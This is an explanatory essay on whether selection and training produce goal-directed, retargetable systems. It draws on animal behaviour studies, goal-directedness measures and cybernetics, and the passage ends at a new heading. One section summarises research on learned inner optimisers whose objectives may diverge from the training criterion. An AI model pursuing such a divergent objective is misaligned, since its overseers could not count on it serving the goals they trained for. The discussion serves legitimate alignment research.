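# Whether black-box optimisation tends to produce goal-directed, steerable behaviour

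## What black-box optimisation, goal-directed and steerable mean

Black-box optimisation is any process that improves systems by scoring what they do, without specifying how they work inside. Natural selection does this to organisms, evolutionary algorithms do it to computer programs, and, in a looser sense, training does it to the neural networks behind modern AI. Many of the resulting systems behave as if they were pursuing a goal. A salmon, for example, finds its way back to the stream where it hatched, and a game-playing network wins from positions that never came up in its training. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how regularly such processes produce goal-seeking systems, and about how easily anyone could redirect those systems to new goals without making them less capable. Part of the disagreement arises because their fields use the key words differently.

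### Variation, scoring and retention

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard conditions for natural selection in 1970: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that matter. When all three conditions hold, the population changes. Survival and reproduction act as an implicit score, and heredity retains whatever scored well. The process that selects is the outer optimiser, and what it scores is the selection criterion.

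Keeping partial successes can make a search much faster. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) reworks an example of Richard Dawkins's: a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each, which opens on the phrase METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Spinning all the wheels afresh once a second would take 26²³ tries on average, or about 10²⁵ years. Keeping each correct letter cuts this to at worst about 23 × 26 tries, or ten minutes, when the letters have to come right in a fixed order. If they can come right in any order, Arthur's approximation gives about a minute and a half. Arthur adds that evolution has no target phrase; the example only shows how fast retention can build something improbable. Variation must also be limited, because if correct letters are scrambled too often, nothing accumulates and the search is effectively random again.

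An evolution strategy runs the same loop on a computer. Suppose that a neural network controls a walking robot, and let θ stand for the list of its connection strengths, or weights. The algorithm makes n copies of θ, adds a little random noise εᵢ to each copy, lets each one drive the robot for a minute, and records the distance. In the simplest version the best copy becomes the parent of the next generation. Another common version uses all of the copies:

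θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Here Fᵢ is how far copy i walked relative to the average, σ is the size of the noise and α is the size of the step. The update moves the weights toward the noise added to copies that walked farther than average and away from the noise added to those that walked less far. The algorithm receives only one number about each copy, so it would run just as well if the controller were a lookup table.

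In the engineers' strict sense, black-box optimisation is optimisation without gradients, which means without information about whether a small change to each parameter would raise or lower the score. *PyPop7* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), a software library of such methods, uses "black-box", "derivative-free" and "zeroth-order" interchangeably.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, is not black-box optimisation in the strict sense, because it uses the network's internal structure. Its rule is s ← s − η∇L, where s is the set of weights, L the training loss (a measure of error), ∇L the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight, and η the step size. To compute ∇L, the algorithm has to work backwards through the network layer by layer. Gradient descent is black-box in a wider sense, because the loss depends only on the network's outputs and does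 not specify whether the network should reach them by memory, by a rule of thumb or by planning ahead. The wider sense is more useful here, because the question of goals arises only when the internal design is left open.

Arthur seems too quick to count gradient descent as a full case of cumulative selection on the ground that weights near a good solution change less and so last longer. In the lock example, variation is blind and selection comes afterwards, whereas in gradient descent the derivative determines the direction of each change beforehand, and the randomness lies mainly in which training examples the algorithm draws. This matters in practice because, as Duan and colleagues note, blind sampling works poorly as the number of parameters grows, whereas a gradient gives a direction for all the weights at once.

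The two processes also search over different things. CuriousApe11 (2023) pointed out in a LessWrong forum question, *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, that natural selection works on the brain's architecture, initial wiring and learning rules. Gradient descent is itself a learning rule, and engineers choose both the rule and the architecture they apply it to. On this view, gradient descent is more like the learning an animal does within its lifetime than like natural selection. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this is basically correct, but noted that others, including Steven Pinker, give lifetime learning a much smaller role. So applying a finding about evolved animals to trained networks requires an argument that the finding depends on scoring and retention, which the processes share, and not on blind variation or on what varies.

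### A fixed end and varying means

William James gave the classic description of goal-directed behaviour in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890, reprinted 1918). Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet if nothing is in the way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another route. James made the same comparison between air bubbles, which stay trapped under an upturned jar of water, and a live frog, which explores until it finds the rim. Romeo's end is fixed and he can change his path indefinitely to reach it, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to block them.

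James took this varying of means as the mark of a mind, but one of his own examples casts doubt on that. Physiologists had found that when they put acid on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wiped it off with its right foot. After they amputated that foot, it would often use the left one. Some concluded that the spinal cord has purposes. James reported the argument without saying whether he agreed, and a chapter later he compared the regularity of the same wiping movements to that of a jumping-jack's. A more cautious conclusion is that varying the means does not prove a mind.

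The philosopher Ernest Nagel defined goal-directedness by behaviour, without reference to a mind. He held that goal-directed systems share two features, persistence and plasticity. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate both with a homing torpedo. The torpedo is persistent because, although the noise of passing whales can draw it off course, it turns back towards the ship once the noise has gone. It is plastic because it finds the ship whether it starts from the south or the west. A bacterium swimming towards sugar shows both features too. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), a chapter that adopts Nagel's two features, states that this kind of goal-directedness requires no intention.

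Biologists use "plasticity" more broadly, to mean an individual organism's capacity to respond differently to different conditions within its lifetime, whether or not the responses serve a single end. The word is best kept for that sense. Combining Nagel's and James's accounts gives a definition that doesn't use the word. Behaviour is goal-directed if it reaches the same end from different starting points, and by different means when there are obstacles.

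A marble in a bowl is the standard objection to defining goal-directedness by behaviour, because it returns to the bottom when pushed and ends up there wherever on the side it is released. Nagel excluded the marble because it has no internal parts that adjust to one another. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, judges that no version of this approach has worked, because none manages to exclude the marble and single out one goal for each process while also covering goals that cannot be reached, such as a salmon's natal stream that has dried up. He thinks that either the systems we call goal-directed share an inner representation of the goal, or people project the whole category onto nature.

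Lee and McShea get round the problem by treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree, and they devised numerical measures of it. A barrier like James's card also helps to show the degree. A barrier across the bowl stops the marble. In his essay *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint compares a ball rolling into a valley under gravity alone with a ball helped by a robot whose task is to get it to the bottom. The robot gets the ball past barriers that would stop it under gravity alone. The marble is slightly goal-directed, and the robot is much more so. Okasha's worry about inner causes remains, but it concerns how a system produces its behaviour, which the definition deliberately leaves open.

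### Steering and being steered

A system is steerable, or retargetable, if a small change to its input or internal state changes its goal while it stays skilled at reaching goals. A thermostat with a working dial is steerable, because a quarter-turn makes it hold a different temperature just as well. A thermostat with its dial welded at 20 degrees still holds a room at that temperature as well as any other, but it isn't steerable because nobody can change its target.

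Flint treats retargetability as separate from robustness, which is the range of disturbances a system can absorb and still reach its target. A robot that carries a vase to a given spot is highly retargetable, since altering a few memory registers sends the vase elsewhere. No comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different place in its valley. A tree falls in between, because it grows towards its mature form even after someone cuts off branches, but changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genetic code in all of its cells at once. The robot is easy to redirect because its goal is stored in one place, apart from the machinery that does the carrying, and the tree has no such place. The definition does not specify who has access to the registers.

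### A ladder of mechanisms

Very different mechanisms can produce useful behaviour. It helps to order them by how much a system's actual or predicted results influence what it does next.

1. **Fixed response.** A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, whatever the kick achieves. Nagel used the knee reflex as a case of behaviour that an organism's evolved make-up fully specifies and that nobody would call goal-directed.

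2. **Conditional rule.** *Portia*, a genus of hunting spiders, makes long detours to reach prey, even when the detour takes the prey out of sight. On the account by Louise Barrett that Okasha reports, the spider does not plan the route. At each moment it chooses a direction by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view, and in its normal surroundings this rule traces out an efficient path.

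3. **Feedback controller.** A thermostat compares the temperature of the room with a set point and acts to shrink the difference. Unlike the spider's rule, it contains something that stands for the end state, and so it can correct for an open window that its designer never considered.

4. **Learner.** A rat presses a lever for food. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests of whether the pressing is goal-directed or a habit: whether the rat stops once experimenters have made the food unattractive to it, and whether it can learn that a different action now brings the food. He argues that rats pass both. Okasha finds the second test too demanding as a general requirement, since an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without grasping what causes what.

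5. **Planner.** TreeQN, a program that learns to choose actions from reward, looks ahead through a branching tree of predicted future states before it evaluates an action. Its designers built the look-ahead in; training did not discover it.

The rungs classify mechanisms, whereas goal-directed behaviour is defined by what a system does, so a higher rung need not mean more goal-directed behaviour. If Barrett is right, *Portia* is on a low rung, yet it still gets round obstacles as Romeo does. It should fail if its surroundings change so that the horizontal lines no longer lead to the prey, and that failure would reveal the simpler mechanism. A higher rung also doesn't mean a system is better adapted. The human body has the knee reflex, temperature control and the ability to plan a journey, and the knee reflex would be too slow to be useful if it had to be planned.

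### Being optimised and optimising

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if anything. It defines an "optimiser" as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The paper's example of something that is optimised but is not an optimiser is a bottle cap. It keeps water in a bottle reliably because people searched through possible designs until they found one that did, but the cap itself doesn't search. By the same definition, gradient descent is an optimiser, but an ordinary image classifier trained by gradient descent is not, however accurate it is.

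Whether something is an optimiser in this sense depends on its internal structure, which we can't simply infer from its behaviour. We could always describe a bottle cap as pursuing the goal of behaving like a bottle cap, but that doesn't help us predict anything. The thermostat falls between the cap and an optimiser because it directs the room towards an end and corrects its errors, but does not compare alternative plans. Of the examples on the ladder, only TreeQN is clearly an optimiser. When an outer optimiser produces such a system, one search selects the system and the system itself carries out another. Hubinger and colleagues call this inner search mesa-optimisation, and its objective may differ from the criterion used to select the system. They illustrate this with evolution and humans, but warn in a footnote that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny.

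### Three strengths of the convergence claim

An outcome is convergent if independent lineages or training runs reach it from different starting points because the task favours it. The idea that goal-directedness is convergent comes in three strengths:

- **The feedback claim:** selection favours systems that detect deviations from some end state and correct them.
- **The many-goals claim:** selection favours mechanisms that can serve many different goals, so that a small change redirects them.
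- **The long-term-goals claim:** selection favours systems with coherent goals that reach far into the future and hold across situations.

The body provides plenty of evidence for the feedback claim; Nagel's own example was the regulation of the water content of human blood. But that evidence does not establish the other two claims. The system that regulates blood water has only one goal, and the thermostat with the welded dial shows that good feedback control can exist without any way to change the target. To support the many-goals claim, an experimenter would have to change the goal and find that the same machinery pursues the new one about as well.

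Showing that a system is retargetable would not establish that it has long-term goals. A delivery robot that accepts a new address every ten minutes is highly retargetable, but it may have no preference about what happens next week. Evidence of long-term goals would have to show that a system's choices across varied settings consistently pursue one distant outcome, including in settings where training did not reward pursuing it. Finding that the system performs an internal search would not be enough either. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

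## How to tell goal-directed behaviour from a well-tuned response

Any behaviour maximises some objective. The knee reflex, for example, perfectly maximises an objective that gives one point whenever a kick follows a tap. Such an objective is as empty as a bottle cap's supposed goal of behaving like a bottle cap. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that, if the choice of objectives is wide enough, every system that always responds to the same situation in the same way is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions.

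MacDermott and colleagues mention two ways to exclude objectives of this kind. One is to require that the goal concern results in the world, such as whether a mouse gets its cheese, rather than the movements that produce them. The other is to penalise complicated objectives, so that one that merely lists everything a system does is given little weight. Neither rules out a well-tuned response, which regularly produces a useful result but does not depend on it. To detect such a response, an experimenter has to change the situation so that it no longer produces the result, then see whether the system keeps responding the same way or changes its behaviour to get the result.

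### Blocking the usual route

The best-known attempt to do this with an animal involves the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket to feed her larvae, drags it to the threshold of her burrow, goes inside briefly, and comes out to pull it in. In the popular story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She drags it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again, repeating this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight in. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in 1963, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made it famous. Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

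In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the results had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported the experiment in 1879, saw one wasp repeat the routine forty times. But in another colony of the same species, after a few trials, the wasps seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested a wasp that stopped making the extra visit after four displacements on two of the days and after seven on the last. Wooldridge's probable source described the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

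Jane Brockmann's 1985 version is the most systematic. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different places around the burrow, in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in, five gave up searching, and four dropped out for other reasons.

The twelve persistent wasps did not clearly fail. They fetched their prey from fifteen different places, so they did reach the same end from different starting points. They didn't show a second way of getting it underground, but once Brockmann left the prey where the wasp had put it, the wasp always drew it in. Brockmann thought that repeating the visit to the burrow was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, noticed that some of them use the visit to turn round, so they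 would have to learn a new movement to skip it.

Passing the test can be just as hard to interpret. Brockmann listed six natural reasons why prey might be missing when a wasp comes out, and Teschner saw caterpillars slide down sandy slopes by themselves. Wasps may therefore have evolved a good rule for missing prey, much as *Portia* seems to have evolved one for detours. An obstacle is more informative if the animal's ancestors are unlikely to have met it, or if the animal deals with it in a new way. The best candidate is a single observation of one wasp, Teschner's number 91. After failing six times to grab her caterpillar on a steep slope before it slid, she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the opening and braked it with her legs while she turned.

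Rigidity at one stage of a task is also weak evidence of rigidity at other stages. The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends found that one species of digger wasp would repeat the drag and the visit up to twenty times. But when he and his wife changed the number of caterpillars in an artificial nest, wasps of the same species used a single inspection to adjust how much food they brought later.

### Making the outcome worthless

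In outcome devaluation, the experimenter changes how much an animal values an outcome, rather than blocking the route to it. Adams and Dickinson first reported this in 1981, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, away from the lever, they injected one group with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after the rats had eaten pellets. A second group received pellets and injections at separate times. When both groups got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced pellets, and the rats that had learnt to associate the pellets with illness pressed less.

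Withholding the pellets is essential to the design. If pressing had still delivered them, a rat could have learnt to press less simply because pressing was now punished. Without pellets, the drop in pressing has to come from combining two things the rat learnt separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. A habit, in the psychologists' sense, is a link from a stimulus to a response. Past reward strengthened the link, but the link contains no information about what the reward was, so a change in the pellets' value doesn't affect it until pressing delivers them again. During training, a rat pressing out of habit may behave exactly like one pressing to get pellets.

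A rat's lever press can start as a goal-directed action and become a habit. After moderate training, rats work less for a devalued food, but after extensive training they often keep pressing for it. Dickinson argued that this happens because highly trained rats no longer experience the reward rate changing with how much they press, so nothing reminds them that the food depends on their pressing. As evidence that this is the cause, rather than the amount of training itself, he pointed out that brief training also favours habit if the reward rate hardly varies with the rate of pressing.

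Even in rats the change doesn't always happen. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, animals trained to work for alcohol still worked less when they had just had some, even after at least 100 training sessions. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that insensitivity developed in rats working for sucrose but not in rats working for grain pellets, although both pressed at similar rates and each group had only five rats.

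The effect has been much harder to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce it. In the first, 74 students learnt to press a foot pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to the wrist on the same side. Some had two training trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses fell by an average of 74% on that side and 2% on the live side, and the longer training made no significant difference. The second experiment used an unpleasant noise and up to 96 trials per signal, and the third compared 32 repetitions with 160 under time pressure. The last two were attempts to repeat the one earlier success, in which people pressed keys for snacks and were then fed one snack until they were full. Those who had trained for three days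 cut back less on pressing for that snack than those who had trained for one. In the final attempt, the three-day group had pressed about 11,400 times on average and the one-day group about 2,100, but both groups cut back equally.

These are null results, and longer training might have worked; de Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a habit. They also point out that the test defines habit and goal-directed control as opposites, a problem that more training wouldn't solve. Someone who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit, or an ordinary habit and weak goal-directed control. Healthy volunteers may also form habits but override them in the laboratory. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do badly on such tests, and de Wit and colleagues think the evidence points more to weaker goal-directed control than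 to stronger habits.

More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training produced habits in a game people played on their phones outside the laboratory. However, the more engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had more training and more rewards. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a different test, which leaves the reward's value alone but makes responding prevent the reward instead of producing it. That test did not detect the change to habit either.

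### Scoring how well a goal predicts

Both kinds of experiment usually end in a judgement that a behaviour is or isn't goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues propose a continuous score instead, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start from Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

Their example is a mouse that stands midway between two places where there may be cheese. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can see which. Suppose it walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. To score it, we first write down the goal as a utility function U, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Next we need to know how a mouse with that goal would behave, without assuming that it is perfectly competent. For each average utility that the mouse could attain,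 we take the behaviour that attains exactly that average and is otherwise as random as possible. This is the "maximum entropy" part, and it keeps extra assumptions to a minimum. For a single choice, it gives

p(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′, s))

where p(d | s) is the predicted probability of action d in situation s, U(d, s) is the utility expected from that action, and the sum covers all the available actions d′. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the predicted mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the better action more and more reliably.

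The score compares these predictions with a blind guess:

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log p(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over all the decisions the system makes, and E is the average over what the system does. For the mouse, the best β is the one that predicts an 80% chance of approaching the cheese. The average log probability is then 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2, or about −0.50, while a coin toss gives ln ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moved at random would score zero.

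Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β gives the same predictions. A system also scores zero for any goal its actions cannot affect. Less intuitively, a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 0.69 too, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could put a minus sign on such scores.

They tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal square without going over a cliff while a wind sometimes blew it off course. The agent made a fixed share of its moves at random and otherwise took the best action. As the random share rose from 0.1 to 0.7, the score for the true goal fell from 2.4 to 0.003. The fall is expected, but 2.4 is a surprisingly low starting point, because a fully optimal agent in their other experiment scored 37.8. A likely reason is that the formula predicts serious mistakes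 to be much rarer than minor ones, whereas this agent's random moves were as likely to take it over the cliff as into an empty square. If so, a system that has the goal can still score low because its mistakes don't follow the pattern the formula predicts.

The goal is often unknown, and the measure is then the highest score that any utility function in a whole class achieves. Finding it is trivial for the mouse, which can only prefer cheese, prefer to avoid it, or be indifferent. For the grid, MacDermott and colleagues used a small neural network to represent the utility of each square and adjusted the network and β together by gradient ascent. This search can miss the best utility function, so the result is only a lower bound. For the partly random agents, this score fell from 26.1 to 0.10 over the same range. It started far above the known-goal score, presumably because the search could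 find a utility function that penalised the cliff less.

The two scores also diverged when the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The optimal agent's known-goal score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. Its unknown-goal score stayed above 32 throughout, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its movements better. A high unknown-goal score therefore doesn't guarantee that the goal found is the one the designers rewarded.

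If the utility functions can depend on the system's own actions, they include the trivial objective of doing whatever the system already does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would tell us little. The score can also be misleadingly low if the chosen variables leave out what the system pursues. Computing it requires running other policies in the same environment, so recordings of behaviour are not enough, and the calculation may be infeasible for large problems.

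Another limit applies to claims about long-term goals. Suppose an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the agent must then score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. This makes goal-directedness easier to detect, because nobody has to wait a week, but we cannot tell from a high score for tomorrow's state whether that state is the end or only a means.

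### From behaviour to mechanism

Systems with quite different internal structures can perform a task equally well. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes 50 evolutionary runs in which simulated creatures, each with a network of at most eight elements, had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. After 60,000 generations, 13 runs had produced creatures that did this perfectly. In six of those runs the networks had feedback loops, and in the other seven signals ran only one way, from sensors to motors. An observer could not distinguish the two kinds of network by their scores. In a harder version that needed more memory, evolution produced more interconnected networks, but Albantakis notes that a one-way network with enough elements and time could in principle solve any task.

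Perturbation has the same weakness, because a system can get round an obstacle without representing the end it reaches. Outcome devaluation supports a stronger inference. If a rat stops pressing a lever without having received the devalued pellets there, it must have stored something about them that affects what it does. But the test doesn't show what form that information takes. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sucrose, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After a single pairing of sucrose with illness, the rats performed the second action less, but only those that had tasted the sucrose again also performed the first action less. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a learnt association with the reward drove the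 second action, while the value the rat had experienced for itself controlled the first. So a rat can pass the test by either process, and it can fail without having formed a habit, because it hasn't yet found out that the sucrose now tastes bad.

MEG doesn't directly measure mechanism, because it scores behaviour only in the situations where the system was observed. A habitual rat and a goal-directed rat that press identically in training would get the same score there. MacDermott and colleagues suggest computing the score after deliberately changing the environment, which would in effect combine MEG with the other tests. They also propose letting the utility functions depend on a network's internal states. Researchers can also alter a trained network's internal states directly to see whether its behaviour then serves a different goal.

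## When changing conditions favour flexible behaviour over fixed responses

Selection keeps whatever scores well, and a fixed response can score very well. Flexible behaviour needs sensors and often memory, so it should spread only where the gain in score outweighs the resources these require. A simple maze helps show when this happens.

### Ten junctions

A walker must pass ten junctions in a row, each with a left path and a right path. Before every trial, a coin toss at each junction determines which path is blocked. A single wrong turn means failure. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely layouts.

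A walker with a fixed list of turns gets through ten junctions only if the layout matches the list, which happens once in 1,024 trials on average. No other list does better. A table with the right list for every layout would always get the walker through, but it would need 1,024 rows, and the walker would have to know the whole layout before setting out. For 20 junctions the table would need more than a million rows, and filling them in would use a great many of the outer optimiser's trials. A walker that looks at each junction as it comes and takes the open path always gets through with that one rule, however many junctions there are.

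Flexible behaviour can therefore have a simpler mechanism than a large store of fixed responses. The local rule is a conditional rule, like *Portia*'s, with no plan and no representation of the exit. It works because the walker can see the blockage when it chooses a path. If both paths looked open but one ended in a wall around the corner, looking would be no better than following the list, and the walker would need a map or the chance to turn back.

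The fixed list does badly here only because the blockages are unpredictable. Suppose instead that the left path is open 99% of the time at every junction. A walker that always turns left then gets through in about 90% of trials (0.99¹⁰), while one that looks but misjudges 2% of junctions gets through in about 82% (0.98¹⁰). The fixed response does better even if we ignore the resources needed to build and use eyes.

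### The price of flexibility

Suppose that a response earns a payoff B when it suits the conditions and nothing when it doesn't. A fixed response suits the usual condition, which holds with probability p, so it earns pB on average. A flexible response follows a cue that is right with probability q, and the equipment for following it costs c, so it earns qB − c. The flexible response does better when

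q − p > c/B

With B = 10, c = 1 and q = 0.98, the flexible response yields 8.8 however often conditions change. The fixed response yields 5 if its usual condition holds half the time (p = 0.5) and 8 if it holds 80% of the time (p = 0.8). It yields more than the flexible response only when p exceeds 0.88.

Changing conditions are therefore not enough to favour flexibility. If the cue is right only 60% of the time, the flexible response gains 5, the same as a fixed response that suits the conditions half the time. Higher stakes help flexibility. If B rises to 100 while c stays at 1, and the cue is right 98% of the time, a fixed response does better only if it suits the conditions more than 97% of the time. If a wrong response also causes damage D, flexibility is better when (q − p)(B + D) > c, so with B = 10 and D = 90 the threshold is again 97%. An animal may thus benefit from watching for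 a rare predator even if the same amount of watching would not be worthwhile for a slightly better meal.

The letter c covers very different disadvantages. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) reviews several that apply to learning. An inexperienced animal wastes time and takes risks. Bumblebees need practice before they can handle a new kind of flower efficiently, and some fledglings die because they are not yet good at finding food. Gathering and storing information takes energy. An animal also has to grow and maintain the nervous tissue that makes learning possible, even if it never learns anything useful.

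### Matching variety with variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, worked out a minimum for how varied a system's responses must be. His law of requisite variety starts by counting. Let V(D) be the number of disturbances that can occur, V(R) the number of different responses the system can make, and V(O) the number of different outcomes. If any given response leads to a different outcome under each disturbance, then

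V(O) ≥ V(D) / V(R)

In the maze, the disturbances are the 1,024 layouts, a response is a complete route, and we can take the outcome to be the pattern of right and wrong turns. The fixed list gives only one response, so all 1,024 patterns can occur. To guarantee no wrong turns, a walker must be capable of 1,024 different routes. Both the table, with its 1,024 rows, and the local rule, a single instruction, can produce them. Ashby's law sets a minimum for the variety of behaviour, and a small mechanism may be enough to meet it.

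Variety alone is useless if the responses don't match the disturbances. A walker that tosses a coin at each junction can take all 1,024 routes and still gets through only once in 1,024 trials. The version of the law for probabilities takes this into account:

H(O) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R | D)]

H is uncertainty measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(R | D) is the uncertainty about the response once we know the disturbance, so the bracket measures how closely the responses depend on the disturbances. For the coin-tossing walker, H(R) and H(R | D) are both 10 bits, so the bracket is zero and all 10 bits of uncertainty about the layout remain in the outcome. For the walker that looks, H(R) is 10 bits and H(R | D) is zero, so the bracket is 10 bits and the outcome can be certain. If this walker misjudges 2% of junctions, the bracket falls to about 8.6 bits and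 at least 1.4 bits of uncertainty remain in the outcome.

Ashby's law also assumes that different disturbances would lead to different outcomes if the system did not respond. A tortoise's shell violates that assumption because it stops both a fox's teeth and a falling stone without any change in the tortoise's behaviour. Thick insulation can likewise replace a thermostat up to a point. Where passive protection like this takes few resources, selection is less likely to produce flexible behaviour.

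The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis applies a similar idea to evolution. It holds that the function of cognition is to enable organisms to deal with environmental complexity, meaning variety in the conditions they face. "Function" has its evolutionary sense here, so the thesis claims that selection kept cognition because it helped organisms deal with complexity, much as selection kept hearts because they pump blood. Unlike Ashby's law, the thesis could be false of a particular lineage. Mery notes, for instance, that vocal learning in songbirds may bring an advantage in sexual selection. A defender could reply that potential mates are also part of a complex environment, but broadening the word "environment" makes it harder to find evidence against the thesis.

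Even if the thesis is right, it does not predict cognition in every varied environment. The many shades of brown on a forest floor matter to a beetle only if they affect which action is best. Even then, the beetle needs a reliable cue that does not take too many resources to detect.

### Change within a lifetime and between generations

Whether learning evolves depends partly on when conditions change. In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens distinguished change within an animal's lifetime from change between generations. Learning should evolve when conditions differ between generations but stay fairly steady within each lifetime.

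Suppose an animal eats 50 meals in its life. At each meal it can choose red or blue berries, and only one kind is nourishing. If red berries are always the nourishing kind, an animal with an inborn preference for red gets 50 good meals. An animal that has to learn by trying gets 49.5 on average, because its first choice is a guess, and it also uses extra resources to be able to learn. If a coin toss decides once per generation which kind is nourishing, the inborn preference gives 25 good meals on average, and learning still gives 49.5. If there is a new coin toss before every meal, both animals average 25, because the last meal doesn't help predict the next one, and the learner still uses the extra resources without any benefit.

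The berry example leaves out another alternative, an inborn rule that responds to a cue. If nourishing berries always smelt sweet, an animal born with the rule "eat what smells sweet" would get 50 good meals in all three cases. The walker in the maze has a similar rule, and learning would not improve it because a blocked path looks blocked in every generation. Mery similarly distinguishes ordinary plasticity, in which a predetermined stimulus produces a predetermined response, from learning, which lets the individual change which stimulus it responds to or how it responds. Changing conditions can therefore favour flexibility without favouring learning, which helps when the meaning of the available cues changes between generations but stays the same long enough within a lifetime for the animal to use what it has learnt.

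### Spreading the risk

When the nourishing berry changes once per generation, the inborn preference for red gives 50 good meals in some generations and none in others. The average is 25, but a single generation without food would wipe out the lineage. When the same conditions affect a whole lineage at once, its growth over many generations depends on multiplying the results, so the geometric mean is the right measure. Bet-hedging is an alternative to flexible behaviour that does well by this measure. Members of the lineage differ at random, so some of them suit whatever conditions arise.

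A hypothetical desert plant lives where each year is equally likely to be wet or dry. A seed that germinates in a wet year leaves five seeds, and one that germinates in a dry year leaves none. A seed that stays dormant survives until the next year. If all the seeds germinate every year, their number is multiplied by 2.5 on average, but the first dry year wipes them out. If a random three-eighths of the seeds germinate each year, a wet year multiplies their number by 2.5 and a dry year by 0.625. The arithmetic mean falls to about 1.56, but the geometric mean is √(2.5 × 0.625) = 1.25, so the lineage grows by 25% a year in the long run. No other fraction gives faster long-run growth.

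These seeds can't sense which years will be wet. If they could do so perfectly, and germinated only in those years, the geometric mean would be √(5 × 1), or about 2.24. A perfect cue therefore beats bet-hedging comfortably unless sensing it uses a lot of the seed's resources, but an imperfect cue may not. If the cue is wrong 2% of the time and each seed makes its own mistakes, the geometric mean hardly falls, to about 2.20. But if all the seeds misread the same warm spell, they all germinate in a dry year about once a century, and the lineage dies out. Such a lineage does best when most seeds follow the cue and some stay dormant regardless. The formula qB − c doesn't account for this danger because it uses an arithmetic mean, which is suitable when individuals make mistakes separately.

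Bet-hedging could also get a lineage through the maze. If a parent had 1,024 offspring and gave each one a different fixed list, exactly one would get through, whatever the layout. If each survivor also had 1,024 offspring, the lineage would persist without any individual looking at a junction. This might be feasible for a plant that scatters thousands of seeds, but not for an elephant, which has far too few calves. The behaviour is not goal-directed in the sense used here, because the variety is in the lineage and no individual gets round an obstacle. Bet-hedging loses its special advantage when programmers score a network by its average result over many trials, because a disastrous trial lowers the average without ending the run.

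### Selecting flies for learning

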